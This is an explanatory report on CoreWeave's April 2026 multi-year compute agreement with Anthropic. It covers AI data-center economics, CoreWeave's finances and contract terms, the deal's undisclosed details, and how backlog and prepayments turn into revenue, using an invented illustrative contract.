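# Anthropic's Compute Agreement with CoreWeave (April 2026)

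## CoreWeave, Anthropic and the market for rented AI computing

CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for artificial intelligence, announced on 10 April 2026 that it would supply Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, under a multi-year agreement. CoreWeave (2026) said the first machines would come online later that year, followed by a phased roll-out. Neither company gave a price. The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026) described the capacity as Nvidia chips in data centers across the United States.

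The agreement is part of a young market in which AI developers rent most of their machines from other companies. People in the industry call the capacity to train and run AI models "compute" and measure it in chips, dollars or electrical power.

### What an AI data center does

The basic machine is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Chipmakers first designed GPUs to draw images for video games, which takes many small calculations at once. Neural networks, the kind of program behind Claude, need similar arithmetic in far larger amounts. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI companies use.

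A new AI model is a huge collection of random numbers, and training adjusts them until the model predicts text well. Engineers split the work over thousands of GPUs. Each GPU processes its share of the text, calculates how the numbers should change, and exchanges its results with the others before the next step begins. The chips therefore have to sit close together on a very fast network, and one faulty machine can hold up all the rest. This is why CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* covers at length technical details such as network links of 800 gigabits per second and software that spots a failing or slow machine before it delays a job.

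Inference is the use of a finished model. When someone sends Claude a question, a group of GPUs holding a copy of the model computes the answer a word or part of a word at a time. One person's request does not depend on another's, so a company can spread copies of the model over many sites. Demand for inference also follows the working day, unlike demand from a training run. Delay matters more for inference than for training, so CoreWeave uses smaller sites near its customers for inference and larger sites for training. It designs both kinds of site so that customers can move capacity from one use to the other.

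Companies usually state computing capacity in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions of watts). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A watt measures how fast a machine draws electricity, so a data center's rating in megawatts is the electrical load it can carry. The number of chips is a less useful measure because each generation differs in speed and power use, and one building may house several generations over its life while its grid connection stays the same size.

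Electricity is also hard to get. CoreWeave lists insufficient power first among the risks to its business, ahead of component shortages, and attributes this to limits on generation and transmission and to rising demand on local grids. Figures in gigawatts can mislead because they may refer to contracted power, which a company has secured by agreement, or to active power, which is connected and available to run machines. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave had about 3.1 gigawatts of contracted power, of which a little over 850 megawatts, or just over a quarter, was active.

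### From Ethereum to AI

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency mining company called Atlantic Crypto. According to NBC New York, Michael Intrator and Brian Venturo, who had helped start a small natural gas hedge fund, founded it with Brannin McBee in 2017. The company mined Ethereum, which at the time meant earning units of the currency by running the calculations that secured its ledger. Ethereum suited the founders because they could mine it with Nvidia GPUs instead of specialised hardware. They kept the first GPU on a pool table in a Wall Street office. Soon GPUs covered the table, and the operation moved to a garage in New Jersey that belonged to Venturo's grandfather.

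CoreWeave first rented out GPUs as a sideline to cryptocurrency mining. Its mining business was at one point the largest Ethereum operation in the United States, and other companies started asking for time on its GPUs because they could not afford the big clouds' prices, according to The Stack's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud*. When mining margins shrank in 2019, the founders renamed the company CoreWeave and turned to renting out GPUs for general computing, The Next Web reported. The AI boom that took off in 2023 made a large stock of Nvidia hardware far more valuable than it had been to miners. CoreWeave listed on Nasdaq on 28 March 2025 at $40 a share, valuing it at about $23 billion.

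CoreWeave grew quickly but lost money over its last three financial years, according to its own figures.

| Year | Data centers at year end | Active power at year end | Revenue | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | about 70 MW | $229 million | $594 million |
| 2024 | 32 | about 360 MW | $1.9 billion | $863 million |
| 2025 | 43 | over 850 MW | $5.1 billion | $1.2 billion |

CoreWeave's 2025 revenue divided by the average of its active power at the start and end of the year comes to a little over $8 million per megawatt. This figure is crude because CoreWeave switched machines on throughout the year, but at that rate a full gigawatt would bring in about $8 billion a year.

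CoreWeave's losses in 2025 came mainly from interest on its debt. In its results for the year, CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $5,131 million and an operating loss of only $46 million, so its revenue nearly covered its operating costs, including depreciation. Its interest expense was $1,229 million, more than the entire net loss.

Most of CoreWeave's revenue comes from multi-year contracts, which averaged about five years at the end of 2025. These contracts are generally "take-or-pay", meaning that customers owe the agreed fee for capacity CoreWeave has delivered, whether or not they use it. Customers can also rent by usage, without a long commitment.

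### Neoclouds and hyperscalers

CoreWeave is the best-known of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It and other neoclouds, such as Lambda and Nscale, compete with the "hyperscalers", the very large general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Hyperscalers sell many services, including website hosting, databases, office software and AI chips. CoreWeave built its cloud only for AI work. Fortune (2025) reported that Intrator compared it to a Maserati and the general clouds to minivans, which can carry children to soccer practice or a couch across campus. The engineering difference is more modest than this comparison suggests. General clouds commonly run software called a hypervisor, which divides one physical machine among several customers. CoreWeave leaves it out and gives the customer the whole machine, which saves the computing time the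 hypervisor would use. Customers renting thousands of GPUs at once have little use for dividing up a single machine.

Amazon and Google design their own AI chips, Trainium and the TPU (tensor processing unit) respectively, and rent them out alongside Nvidia's. CoreWeave buys its GPUs from Nvidia and markets itself partly on getting each new generation running early. It has typically housed this equipment in leased buildings, although it has started to develop its own sites.

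Amazon, Microsoft and Google can pay for data centers partly with profits from retail, software and advertising. CoreWeave had no older business of that size to draw on. In 2025 it spent $10.3 billion on property and equipment, about twice its revenue, while its stock market listing raised $1.5 billion after fees. It borrows most of what it needs, chiefly through loans tied to the equipment and supported by customers' contracts. A neocloud can thus use an AI developer's promise to pay to borrow money for chips. According to Fortune, CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion in asset-backed debt by the end of 2024.

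Several hyperscalers compete with CoreWeave but also rent computing capacity from it, even though they build their own data centers on an enormous scale. Microsoft alone accounted for about 67 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to The Next Web.

### Anthropic in the spring of 2026

Anthropic was by then one of the fastest-growing buyers in this market. On 6 April, four days before the CoreWeave announcement, Anthropic (2026) reported that its run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also reported that more than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as in February.

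Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and it can make a fast-growing company look much larger than its accounts would suggest. Anthropic's later accounts support the $30 billion run rate, which comes to $7.5 billion a quarter. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the prospectus it published that October before selling shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter. Revenue therefore more than doubled between the two quarters, and the CoreWeave deal came at the start of the second.

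When Anthropic announced a larger contract with Amazon the same month, it acknowledged that growth had put an "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure. It said the rise in consumer use in particular had hurt reliability and performance for its free, Pro, Max and Team users, "especially during peak hours". This is the pattern to expect from an inference shortage, because a fixed stock of chips can meet demand at night but fall short in the middle of the working day.

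Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It also admitted there that it had underestimated its compute needs in the past.

Customers were also competing with Anthropic's own researchers for computing capacity. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The company could have eased the shortage by moving chips from research to inference, where the chips and software allowed, but that would have slowed work on its next models, and its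 sales depend on having one of the best. New capacity reduced the need for this tradeoff.

### Why Anthropic rents

Anthropic has tens of billions of dollars in annual sales and promised in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, but building its own data centers is slow. Even buying capacity from others takes planning. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub. On that schedule, it would have had to order its capacity for April 2026 between October 2024 and April 2025, long before it could have known how many people would want to use Claude.

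A cloud company that already has sites, power contracts and chip orders can shorten the wait. At the start of 2026, CoreWeave had more than two gigawatts of contracted power still to bring into use. But the company said in *A Defining Year for The Essential Cloud for AI* that long-term commitments had already taken the "substantial majority" of its new capacity for 2026. Anthropic was joining a queue, which may partly explain why its machines were to arrive later in the year and in phases.

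Renting also spares Anthropic the cost of construction. In 2025 it spent $1.60 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, so it had no surplus from sales to build with. That figure fell to 55 cents in the first half of 2026, but the company still spent only $482 million on property and equipment. By the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Landlords, chip lessors and cloud companies finance most of the hardware, and they can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay them.

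Lenders seem to have been willing to finance this arrangement so far. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, a case study of Anthropic for the research group Epoch AI, Hutcheson (2026) argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing for leading AI models. If that is right, Anthropic's difficulty in the spring of 2026 was mainly getting computing capacity soon enough.

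A customer that rents under a take-or-pay contract still bears the risk of overestimating demand, because it must pay even if the machines stand idle. Getting compute quickly also costs more. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 and acknowledged that it cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. The CoreWeave agreement is a multi-year contract, so its compute is presumably cheaper than short-term capacity, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing the price.

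Anthropic also warned investors that it depends for compute on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it. Forlini reported that they could put their own needs first or learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders. Renting from a neocloud can ease this concern, since CoreWeave does not develop a rival to Claude. But CoreWeave also rents machines to Meta and OpenAI, which develop rival models, so Anthropic still has to compete for its attention.

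By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had moved partway towards running its own sites, under a program it calls Anthropic Direct. The company secures dedicated data centers early and decides later which chips to put in them. Partners find the land and power and operate the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips.

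## What the April 2026 agreement says and leaves unsaid

Neither CoreWeave nor Anthropic has published the contract behind the announcement of 10 April 2026. Outsiders know about it mainly from CoreWeave's press release, an interview that CoreWeave chief executive Michael Intrator gave the same day, and a brief remark he made to analysts in May. The release lists CoreWeave's press office as the only contact and includes a quote from Intrator but none from anyone at Anthropic.

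### The press release

CoreWeave called the deal a "multi-year agreement", unlike the short-term capacity Anthropic was also buying in 2026, but the phrase could mean any term of two years or more. On the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said that contracts for new capacity still averaged about five years, so five years is a reasonable guess for Anthropic's contract. It is also unclear whether the term runs from signing or from the day each batch of machines goes live.

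The stated purpose is to support the "development and deployment" of Claude. Development covers research and training, and deployment means inference, so the phrase covers nearly all of Anthropic's computing. CoreWeave also wrote in the release that Anthropic would run workloads "at production scale", which suggests inference, since "production" in software usually means the live service that customers use. This probably doesn't restrict Anthropic, because CoreWeave's customers can switch machines between training and inference. Intrator told analysts in May that CoreWeave does not know exactly which machines are being used for each. He estimated from their power draw that well over half of its computing was inference.

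According to the release, Anthropic will use CoreWeave's "cloud platform". This suggests that Anthropic is renting a running service, whereas under Anthropic Direct it leases the chips itself. CoreWeave also advertised "industry-leading performance and reliability", but it didn't mention a minimum level of availability or a penalty for missing it, which cloud contracts commonly set.

The agreement is also vague about timing. Compute would come online "starting later this year", with no end date or quantity given, so a single small cluster switched on in late December would be enough. Most of the capacity may have been meant for 2027. Other customers had already taken most of CoreWeave's 2026 capacity, and Intrator said in May that the new commitments from the first quarter would mostly count towards the company's 2027 targets. He was speaking of all the new contracts together, so Anthropic's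 could be an exception.

CoreWeave wrote that the collaboration would begin with a "phased infrastructure roll-out", meaning that the machines arrive in batches, and had the "potential to expand". The second phrase commits neither company to anything. It could refer to an option, which is a right for Anthropic to take more capacity at a price already agreed, or to a hope of doing more business. An option could be worth a lot of money. Agrawal said on CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had raised prices by about 25 per cent in July. An option at the spring price would have protected Anthropic from that increase, while a customer without one would have had to negotiate at the new rates.

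CoreWeave described itself as joining Anthropic's "growing ecosystem of infrastructure partners". Nothing suggests the agreement is exclusive, and Anthropic signed a larger contract with Amazon in the same month.

### What Intrator added

CoreWeave did not name a chipmaker, country or sum of money in the release. On Bloomberg Television, Intrator called the deal a "multibillion-dollar contract" and said the capacity would include a variety of Nvidia chip architectures at data centers in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Both companies declined to give precise financial terms.

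"Multibillion" presumably refers to the whole life of the contract and means at least $2 billion. On the May call, Nehal Chokshi, an analyst at Northland Securities, estimated that CoreWeave's backlog of about $100 billion, the company's own count of revenue expected from signed contracts, corresponded to about two gigawatts of capacity. That is about $50 million per megawatt over the life of the contracts. At this rate, $2 billion would pay for about 40 megawatts and $10 billion for about 200, though these estimates are rough because contracts differ in length and in the chips they cover. CoreWeave had just passed one gigawatt of active power, so Intrator's description fits anything from a modest order to one of the company's larger ones.

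CoreWeave was renting out three generations of Nvidia chips, Ampere (from 2020), Hopper and Blackwell, and had signed its first contracts for the next, Vera Rubin. Intrator did not say which generations Anthropic would get. A mixture would suit a company that both trains and serves models. He told analysts that customers typically buy the newest chips for training, then move them to inference when the next generation arrives. A mixture may also mean that CoreWeave, with little left to sell in 2026, was offering whatever it could free up.

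The two companies withheld the price and exact length of the contract, the conditions under which either side could end it, the number of megawatts, the number and type of chips, and the sites. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic got a good rate without knowing both the price and the quantity. They also can't check whether construction is on schedule to provide the machines promised for 2026, because they don't know the sites.

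### The $6.8 billion figure

A much more exact value has circulated since. *CoreWeave Signs $6.8B Deal to Power Anthropic's Claude* (2026), published by Enterprise DNA, which markets AI agents and apps, described the agreement as "valued at $6.8 billion" and said Anthropic would get Vera Rubin chips. It credits only "CNBC", with no article title, named person or company document.

No filing or statement by either company supports the $6.8 billion figure. Enterprise DNA called the deal one of the largest AI compute commitments "disclosed to date", but the companies had declined to disclose its value. On the May call, Agrawal gave the same number as CoreWeave's capital spending for the first quarter, but nothing connects the two figures. The Vera Rubin detail also fits poorly with Intrator's mention of a "variety" of architectures, although Vera Rubin could be one of them.

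CoreWeave's published totals allow a rough check on whether the figure is possible. Intrator said that CoreWeave had signed more than $40 billion of new commitments in the first quarter, including $21 billion from Meta and $6 billion from Jane Street, a trading firm. That leaves a little over $13 billion for every other contract in the quarter. Anthropic's was apparently one of them, since Intrator said CoreWeave had added Anthropic as a customer in the first quarter, which ended ten days before the announcement. He counted the Meta deal in that quarter too, although it was also announced in April.

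If Intrator was speaking loosely and the contract belongs to the second quarter, the backlog figures leave less room for a large one. The backlog rose from $99.4 billion at the end of March to $104 billion at the end of June, while CoreWeave earned $2.6 billion in revenue. New business, net of any cancellations or changes, therefore came to about $7 billion, and a $6.8 billion contract would have accounted for nearly all of it.

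On the more likely reading, the contract is worth between $2 billion and roughly $13 billion. The $6.8 billion figure falls inside that range, but the range is too wide to support using it as the price of the deal.

### "Nine of the leading ten"

CoreWeave also claimed in the release that, with Anthropic as a customer, "nine of the leading ten AI model providers now leverage CoreWeave's platform". Many readers will have taken this as a fact about the market.

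CoreWeave did not name the ten in April, say who had ranked them, or give a measure such as revenue, number of users or scores on standard tests. It appears to have drawn up the list itself, and it reworded the claim within a month. On the May call, Intrator spoke of "9 of the 10 AI leaders outside of China", a limit the April wording did not have. China has several leading developers, and leaving them out makes it much easier for an American cloud company to reach nine out of ten.

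Intrator also said that the world's "four preeminent AI model developers" relied on CoreWeave, again without naming them. Some of the nine can be identified from the same call, on which he and Agrawal spoke of contracts with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer. Enterprise DNA added Google DeepMind to the list without citing a source. The one missing company is plausibly SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which has enough Nvidia machines to rent them out to Anthropic. CoreWeave has not confirmed this.

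The word "leverage" is vaguer still. Anthropic was one of the nine that "now" used the platform, although its machines were not due until later in the year, so a signed contract seems to have been enough to count, and a small one might have been too. CoreWeave's platform also includes Weights & Biases, software that engineers use to track training runs, and a developer could use it while training models on another company's machines. A developer's model can also run on CoreWeave without the developer being a customer. In August Intrator boasted of CoreWeave's speed and cost in running Kimi, GLM and MiniMax, Chinese models that anyone can download.

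A firmer number from the May call is that ten customers had each committed to spend at least $1 billion with CoreWeave. If the Anthropic contract is worth billions, Anthropic is presumably one of them. But these are not the ten "AI leaders", since they include Jane Street, a trading firm. The "nine of ten" claim is decent evidence that most Western AI developers had some dealings with CoreWeave by the spring of 2026, but we can infer little from it about how much any of them depended on CoreWeave.

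### Later filings and calls

Regular company reports added very little to the announcement of the agreement, although companies often reveal more about a contract in such reports.

On the May call, Intrator mentioned the agreement in one sentence, repeating that it would support the development and deployment of Claude. He gave dollar amounts for Meta and Jane Street but not for Anthropic. In August, he and Agrawal did not mention Anthropic in their prepared remarks, though they discussed newer customers such as the machinery maker Caterpillar and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. They also said CoreWeave had signed more than $25 billion of net new commitments in the first weeks of the third quarter, but did not name the customers in those remarks. CoreWeave's backlog later reached about $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense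 Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). An expansion of the Anthropic contract could be part of that growth, but neither company has announced one.

The best opportunity for disclosure came on 26 October, when Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement that contains its prospectus. There it described several of its compute contracts in detail. Zinner (2026) reported in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can cancel parts of the deal for capacity that Microsoft never delivered, but it can leave the contract early only if Microsoft seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. The terms with SpaceXAI are much looser, because although Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after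 initial periods ending in early 2027.

*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its partners had filed with the US securities regulator in 2026. It identified eighteen relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and landlords. The relationship with CoreWeave was one of only two that appeared in neither side's filings. CoreWeave had mentioned it in an investor presentation and in press releases that it "furnished" to the regulator, which carries less legal liability than filing them.

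The contract is not public either. Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the S-1, and Rijo (2026) goes through them by group in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The fourteen material contracts include two office leases, a credit agreement and a chip lease, but no agreement with CoreWeave. Publishing the contract might not have revealed the price, because Anthropic redacted large parts of the commercial agreements it did attach, including chip prices.

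The contract's absence from the prospectus doesn't mean it is tiny. Anthropic also left out its agreement with Akamai, another cloud company, which is worth about $11.6 billion over seven years. The public knows about that agreement because Akamai reported it. Anthropic's compute commitments had reached roughly $895 billion by November, so even a $10 billion contract would be little more than 1 per cent of the total.

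CoreWeave's own silence is a little more informative, since a few billion dollars matters more to a company of its size. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of seven suppliers' contracts with Anthropic to each supplier's revenue. All four suppliers whose contracts were worth 39 per cent of revenue or more named Anthropic in a filing. Of the three whose contracts were worth about 4 per cent or less, only Amazon did. For CoreWeave, 39 per cent of 2025 revenue is about $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years, so its silence may hint at a smaller contract. But seven companies are too few to establish a rule, and none of them fell between 4 and 39 per cent. A five-year contract worth $6.8 billion would fall in that range, at about 27 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue.

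Anthropic disclosed more about its contracts with two other neoclouds. Its amended filing valued those with Lambda at $34.9 billion and Nscale at up to $44.6 billion, as the technology analyst Nick Patience noted on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic also warned in the filing that it may terminate the Lambda contract because Lambda missed a deadline for a lease, and that the Nscale capacity depends on financing that Nscale has yet to find. CoreWeave, too, has to secure buildings and borrow money before it can deliver, but neither CoreWeave nor Anthropic has said whether Anthropic could end their agreement if CoreWeave were late.

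## How a compute contract becomes revenue

CoreWeave's annual report for 2025 describes how its contracts with large customers usually work. Anthropic may have negotiated different terms, so the usual ones are only a guide to this deal.

### CoreWeave's usual terms

About 98 per cent of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, up from 88 per cent in 2023, came from take-or-pay contracts, which it calls "committed" contracts. Their initial period is generally one to six years. Other customers rent on demand, pay each month for the hours they used, and can leave at short notice. Intrator told analysts that CoreWeave's contracts with companies outside the AI industry also run for four to five years, according to Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025*.

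Customers typically pay part of the price before they get any machines. The average prepayment across CoreWeave's active contracts was 15 to 25 per cent of the total contract value. Prepayment reduces what the customer owes later and gives CoreWeave some protection if the customer runs into financial trouble.

A contract starts either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the agreed capacity. CoreWeave sometimes delivers capacity before the agreed start date and earns revenue early. Large orders commonly arrive in blocks, so a customer can be using and paying for one block while CoreWeave is still installing the next. CoreWeave's current customers have specified Nvidia GPUs in their contracts, so it can't substitute another maker's chips if Nvidia's run short.

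Buyers of large GPU clusters also commonly test them before accepting them, for example by running a trial training job across all the machines. The details vary between contracts. If payment depends on passing the test, the provider earns nothing from a cluster that has power but keeps failing.

Most of CoreWeave's agreements commit it to a stated level of service once the machines are in use. If it falls short, it may owe the customer a refund or a service credit, which is a deduction from the bill. It has had to give such credits, in one case because it lacked enough electricity for a customer's project.

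A customer generally can't get its money back just because it no longer needs the machines. CoreWeave usually offers refunds only if it seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, or if it becomes bankrupt or insolvent. Customers may also end a contract because CoreWeave has missed its service commitments. CoreWeave would then lose the remaining payments and could have to return prepaid money. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft has a similar exit clause.

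CoreWeave's main worry is that a customer will stop paying. A cloud company can normally then cut off service and claim the unpaid fees, but a claim against a bankrupt start-up may be worth little, and CoreWeave would still owe money for its buildings and equipment. It checks customers' finances and may ask for guarantees or letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay if the customer doesn't. It had no credit insurance at the time of the annual report.

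Take-or-pay can also be less strict than it sounds. When CoreWeave calculates what it expects to earn, it subtracts an estimate for reserved capacity that it has the right to resell, so some customers apparently pay less if CoreWeave resells their capacity. CoreWeave also gives the value of some of its biggest contracts as a maximum. For example, OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to pay "up to approximately $11.9 billion" through October 2030.

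### Prepayments and revenue

CoreWeave can't count a prepayment as revenue when the money arrives, because it still owes the customer the service. It records the money as a liability called deferred revenue and moves it into revenue as it provides the service. For committed contracts, it recognizes revenue evenly over the contract period, regardless of how much the customer uses the machines.

CoreWeave's deferred revenue doubled during 2025, from $4.1 billion to $8.2 billion. The company recognized $780 million of the opening balance, or about 19 per cent, as revenue that year. Most prepaid money therefore stays on the balance sheet for years, as expected with five-year contracts.

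A customer that pays years before receiving the service is in effect lending CoreWeave money. When the loan element is significant, CoreWeave adjusts the contract price to reflect it and records interest expense on the prepayment. It then reports somewhat more revenue than it receives in cash, and the interest expense offsets the difference over the life of the contract.

Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave rules out new unsecured debt as revenue jumps 168% to $3.66bn* that CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the three months from November. If prepayments are 15 to 25 per cent of contract value, $9 billion would correspond to contracts worth $36 billion to $60 billion. This is only a rough guide, since the total includes deposits and may include instalments on older contracts. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting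 a strong earnings beat* that Intrator expected prepayments to be one of the main sources of capital for 2027.

### Backlog and remaining performance obligations

CoreWeave publishes two measures of the revenue it has under contract but has not yet earned. One is remaining performance obligations (RPO), a standard accounting measure of the price of all the services a company has contracted to provide but not yet delivered. In calculating RPO, CoreWeave includes amounts it has already billed and subtracts what it expects to lose through service credits, late delivery and the resale of reserved capacity.

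Revenue backlog is CoreWeave's own measure and is broader than RPO. In its third-quarter 2025 results, CoreWeave (2025) defined it as RPO plus "other amounts we estimate will be recognized as revenue" under committed contracts. At the end of 2025, RPO was $60.7 billion and backlog was $66.8 billion. The $6.1 billion difference, about 9 per cent of the backlog, is presumably revenue that CoreWeave expects to earn but that is too uncertain to count as RPO under accounting rules.

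Both measures cover many years and depend on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available. CoreWeave expected to recognize 43 per cent of its RPO, or about $26 billion, by the end of 2027, another 38 per cent over the next two years, and the rest over the three years after that.

### CoreWeave's backlog, 2025–2026

CoreWeave reported a backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025. The backlog rose to $99.4 billion by the end of March (CoreWeave, 2026). It reached $104 billion in June, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026), and $132.5 billion at the end of September.

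Adding each quarter's revenue to the change in backlog gives a rough estimate of net new business.

| Quarter ending | Backlog | Revenue in the quarter | Estimated net new business |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $66.8 billion | $1.6 billion | about $13 billion |
| March 2026 | $99.4 billion | $2.1 billion | about $35 billion |
| June 2026 | $104 billion | $2.6 billion | about $7 billion |
| September 2026 | $132.5 billion | $3.7 billion | about $32 billion |

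New business was very uneven because a few huge contracts make up much of the total. Meta's $21 billion commitment accounts for about three fifths of the first quarter's estimate. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave doubles revenue to $2.1B as AI cloud backlog nears $100B* (2026) dates that commitment to March. A weak quarter may therefore only mean that a customer signed a few weeks later.

Anthropic's share of the backlog cannot be determined. Constellation Research (2026) listed the Anthropic deal among CoreWeave's first-quarter contracts, alongside one with Meta and expanded deals with Cohere and Mistral, but gave no value for it. Intrator's total of more than $40 billion in new commitments for that quarter is at least $5 billion higher than the change in backlog suggests. Anthropic's contract could explain part of the gap if Intrator counted it in the first quarter but CoreWeave added it to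 the backlog only in April, when it announced the deal. Cuts to older contracts and commitments that did not meet CoreWeave's definition of backlog could also contribute to the gap.

But the original contract can't account for most of the growth. Even at $13 billion, roughly the top of its likely range, it would be about a tenth of the September backlog.

### An invented contract, year by year

The following contract is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of Anthropic's actual terms. A customer agrees to pay $6 billion for capacity that arrives in three equal phases. Each phase costs $400 million a year and runs for five years from the day it arrives. The first arrives at the start of year 1, the second in the middle of year 1, and the third at the start of year 2.

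The customer prepays 15 per cent of the contract price, or $900 million, at signing. CoreWeave uses this money to cover 15 per cent of each later bill and collects the other 85 per cent in cash. For simplicity, the example has no service credits or interest adjustments, and CoreWeave counts the full price as backlog.

If every phase arrives on time, the contract produces these figures, in millions of dollars:

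| | Revenue in the year | Backlog at year end | Deferred revenue at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | – | 6,000 | 900 |
| Year 1 | 600 | 5,400 | 810 |
| Year 2 | 1,200 | 4,200 | 630 |
| Year 3 | 1,200 | 3,000 | 450 |
| Year 4 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 270 |
| Year 5 | 1,200 | 600 | 90 |
| Year 6 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

CoreWeave can announce $6 billion of new backlog on the day of signing, before it has earned any revenue from the contract. It earns only a tenth of the price in year 1, because the first phase runs for the whole year, the second for half of it and the third not at all. The contract runs into a sixth year because the later phases start after the first.

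Now suppose that a construction delay holds up the second phase by six months, so that it arrives at the start of year 2 together with the third:

| | Revenue in the year | Backlog at year end | Deferred revenue at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | – | 6,000 | 900 |
| Year 1 | 400 | 5,600 | 840 |
| Year 2 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 660 |
| Year 3 | 1,200 | 3,200 | 480 |
| Year 4 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 300 |
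| Year 5 | 1,200 | 800 | 120 |
| Year 6 | 800 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue in year 1 falls by a third, from $600 million to $400 million. CoreWeave earns the other $200 million in year 6, but in the meantime it may be paying rent on an unfinished building and interest on idle chips.

The delay also makes the backlog at the end of year 1 larger, at $5.6 billion instead of $5.4 billion, because CoreWeave has delivered less of what it sold. A rising backlog can therefore come from slow delivery as well as strong sales. Investors need to look at revenue and active power alongside it.

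CoreWeave does worse if the second phase has a fixed end date. The customer then gets four and a half years of service from that phase instead of five, and CoreWeave permanently loses the $200 million. If the customer has the right to cancel the late phase and does so, CoreWeave's backlog falls by $2 billion, and the company may have to return the $300 million the customer prepaid for that phase.

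### Long contracts when prices are rising

A long contract at a fixed price protects the customer if rental prices rise and CoreWeave if they fall. Prices rose in 2026, and CoreWeave raised its own by about 25 per cent in July. A month later, Intrator told Fortune that prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that even older chips were renting at prices last seen years earlier.

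If the July price increase applied in full to the hypothetical contract, a customer that signed in June would pay $6 billion for capacity that cost $7.5 billion a month later. CoreWeave would have given up $1.5 billion by signing before the increase. If prices had fallen by 25 per cent instead, the customer would be paying $1.5 billion more than the going rate and would still have to pay under the take-or-pay terms.

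Even after a price rise, short contracts may bring in less for CoreWeave than long ones. Suppose it can rent out the same capacity either for five years at a fixed $1.2 billion a year, or for one year at a time starting at $1.5 billion. If the yearly price then falls by 15 per cent a year as newer chips arrive, the short contracts bring in about $5.6 billion over five years, less than the fixed $6 billion. The totals are about equal if the price falls by 11 per cent a year. This assumes that CoreWeave finds a new customer immediately each time. Any idle months would reduce revenue from the short contracts.

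Rents for older chips rose during 2026, which is evidence against a steep decline, but this was a short period of unusual scarcity. CoreWeave warned in its annual report that its prices may fall as competition increases. It has large fixed costs and debts, and long contracts help it borrow.

CoreWeave's costs can still rise after it agrees to a fixed price. It generally orders only the components it needs for customers' contracts, and it had no long-term supplier agreements guaranteeing capacity or payment terms. Suppliers can raise prices at short notice, so CoreWeave may promise a customer computing at a set price for five years before it knows exactly what the chips will cost. Higher electricity prices could also reduce its profit, although it has agreed to buy some of its power in advance.

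CoreWeave benefits slowly from higher prices because most of its revenue comes from committed contracts. On-demand customers provided about 2 per cent of revenue in 2025, so charging them 25 per cent more would have raised total revenue by only about 0.5 per cent. Most of the benefit has to come from new contracts and from machines whose contracts have ended.

In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave introduced more flexible terms, called "Flex Reservations" and "Spot" capacity, for customers whose needs vary. In cloud computing, "spot" usually means spare capacity that the provider sells at a discount and can take back at short notice. These plans let CoreWeave earn some revenue from machines that would otherwise sit idle between longer contracts.

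Anthropic has bought computing on both kinds of terms. If it fixed its price with CoreWeave in April, it avoided the July increase on everything in the original order. It also paid extra for short-term capacity in the third quarter, which could make sense for a fast-growing company if the alternative was turning customers away.

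## How the capacity is built and switched on in phases

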